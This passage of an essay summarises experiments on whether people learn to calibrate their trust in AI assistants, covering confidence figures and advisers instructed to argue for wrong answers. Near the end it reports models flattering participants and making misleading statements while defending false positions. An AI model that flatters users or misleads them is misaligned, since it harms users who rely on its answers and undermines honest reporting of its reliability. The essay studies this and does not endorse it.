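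If a system always overstates its confidence, a user with enough practice might learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, along with its confidence, and decided whether the AI was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. After each trial they found out whether they had been correct, and earned a cent if they had.

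The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task, but its confidence followed different patterns.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
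| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence. In the standard version, their sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, so they became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more cautious.

#### The two things people learned

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a model in which each person translates the AI's stated confidence, c, into her own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

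log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Her baseline trust, b, raises or lowers her estimate regardless of the AI's confidence. Her sensitivity to that confidence is w. If w is 0, she ignores the confidence figures, and if it is negative, she trusts an answer less when the AI is more confident. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every figure at face value.

At the start, participants had an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. With those values, a stated confidence of 50% becomes an estimate of 65%, and 90% becomes 89%, so participants initially trusted the AI too much when its stated confidence was low.

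After each trial the person compares her estimate with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She then adjusts both quantities in proportion to her error:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α and β determine how much one outcome changes her baseline trust (b) and her sensitivity (w), and they can differ between the AI's successes and its failures. Suppose the AI states 90% and is wrong. She had estimated an 89% chance that it was right, so her error is 0 − 0.89. With the average rates for failures in the overconfident version (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), her baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and her sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, she will estimate 82% instead of 89%. Her estimate will drop more when it states 50%, from 65% to 55%.

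The same equations imply that she learns nothing about how to weigh confidence from the outcome of an answer stated at 50%, because log(0.5/0.5) is 0. She learns the most about this when the stated confidence is very high or very low.

By the end of the overconfident version, average baseline trust had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity had risen to nearly 3. People then treated a stated confidence of about 66% as if it meant 50%. The model matched about three-quarters of participants' decisions, so it is a reasonable summary of how they learned, though other rules might fit as well.

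#### Where learning failed

In the reversed version, 44% of participants were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other versions. Those who failed mostly learned to ignore the confidence figures (their average w was 0.01), while those who succeeded learned to interpret them in reverse (−2.15). Real assistants seldom have reversed confidence, so this failure matters less for everyday use than two limits on what people can learn through practice.

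Practice, like relabelling by the developer, can correct calibration but can't create resolution. In the model, a user would need a baseline trust of about −2.3 and a sensitivity of about 1.1 to read "99%" as 95% and "90%" as 55%. No values of these two parameters would help her tell wrong answers from right ones if the system always said "79% sure".

The AI's confidence in Li and Steyvers's study was also an unusually clear signal of whether its answers were correct. Someone who used that signal perfectly would have judged correctness with 97% accuracy, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99. In the language models that Steyvers and colleagues had studied earlier, internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. With a signal that weak, high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct answers are common, so a user would need more examples to learn the pattern and would gain less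 from knowing it.

### Advisers that were always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied learning from conversations rather than from confidence figures. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, this was always the right answer for a helpful adviser and always the wrong answer for an unhelpful one. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants adopted its answer.

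| Final question | Right answers shown after each conversation? | Followed a helpful adviser | Followed an unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was sure of and had right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was sure of and had right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

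People who saw the right answers relied less on the unhelpful adviser. For people who didn't see them, four wrong answers in a row made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because the researchers chose at random who would see the right answers.

Even with feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times. That choice is partly defensible, because the question was the one each person felt least sure about and they had little else to go on. If they assumed the adviser was a chatbot, good experience with chatbots could also outweigh a short run of errors. For example, someone who remembered 18 right answers out of 20 would have a record of 18 out of 24 after the four errors, and would still expect the next answer to be right 75% of the time.

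But these participants did not seem to regard the adviser as 75% reliable. They relied on it even though they distrusted it, rating their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

A good record also led people into error. In the third experiment, participants initially answered the fifth and final question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, but the adviser's answer was always wrong. After four correct answers from the adviser, 67% of participants who received feedback abandoned their own correct answer to the fifth question. They had learned how often the adviser was right, but this did not help them recognise its wrong answer. A statement of overall accuracy has the same weakness.

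#### Noticing an error without doubting the adviser

People without feedback noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions they felt sure about, they adopted the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those whose adviser had been consistently wrong relied on it just as much in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

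Reliance was high from the start, as was baseline trust in Li and Steyvers's experiment. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the language model in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Feedback therefore served mainly to lower the trust people started with.

Unlike ordinary assistants, these advisers argued for wrong answers on purpose and were wrong every time. Participants earned nothing for being right, and most were students at one university. The advisers also gave no confidence figures, so the experiments do not show whether an honest "55% sure" would have made people more sceptical. Even so, the experiments show that users cannot be expected to discover an assistant's error rate just by talking to it.

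### Learning outside the laboratory

Ordinary users rarely get the feedback that made learning possible in these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know. The outcome of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear. A rejected job application has many possible causes besides a bad cover letter, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

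Users also decide which feedback they get, because they learn whether an answer is right mainly by checking it. A user who believes inflated confidence figures will check too little, so she will discover most errors only if they cause trouble. If the assistant instead understates its confidence, she will spend time checking even its best answers, find that nearly all are right and learn to trust them more. Users are therefore less likely to discover overconfidence than underconfidence.

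Users would also learn slowly. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. A user who finds out whether one answer in ten was correct would need 500 answers to see as many outcomes, and she would have to remember the confidence figure given with each answer.

By then the developer may have replaced the model. This happened to Jones and colleagues, who had to use GPT-5 for their last experiment after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people less often (in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5), but it made misleading statements more often when arguing for wrong answers (84% compared with 66%). GPT-4.5 had sometimes abandoned a false position during a conversation, but GPT-5 never did. Users who had learned to conclude that the assistant was wrong only when it backed down would have had to unlearn that habit.

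A developer could supply some of the missing feedback. After a major update, the assistant could offer ten questions on a subject the user cares about, show its answers with their confidence figures, and then reveal which were right. Behzad and colleagues gave their participants ten practice cases like these but didn't test what effect the practice had. The developer could also show the assistant's record on similar questions, so that each user wouldn't have to compile one. That record would need to come from the current model. Until the developer had tested the new version on enough questions about train times, a label based on the old results should name the version tested.
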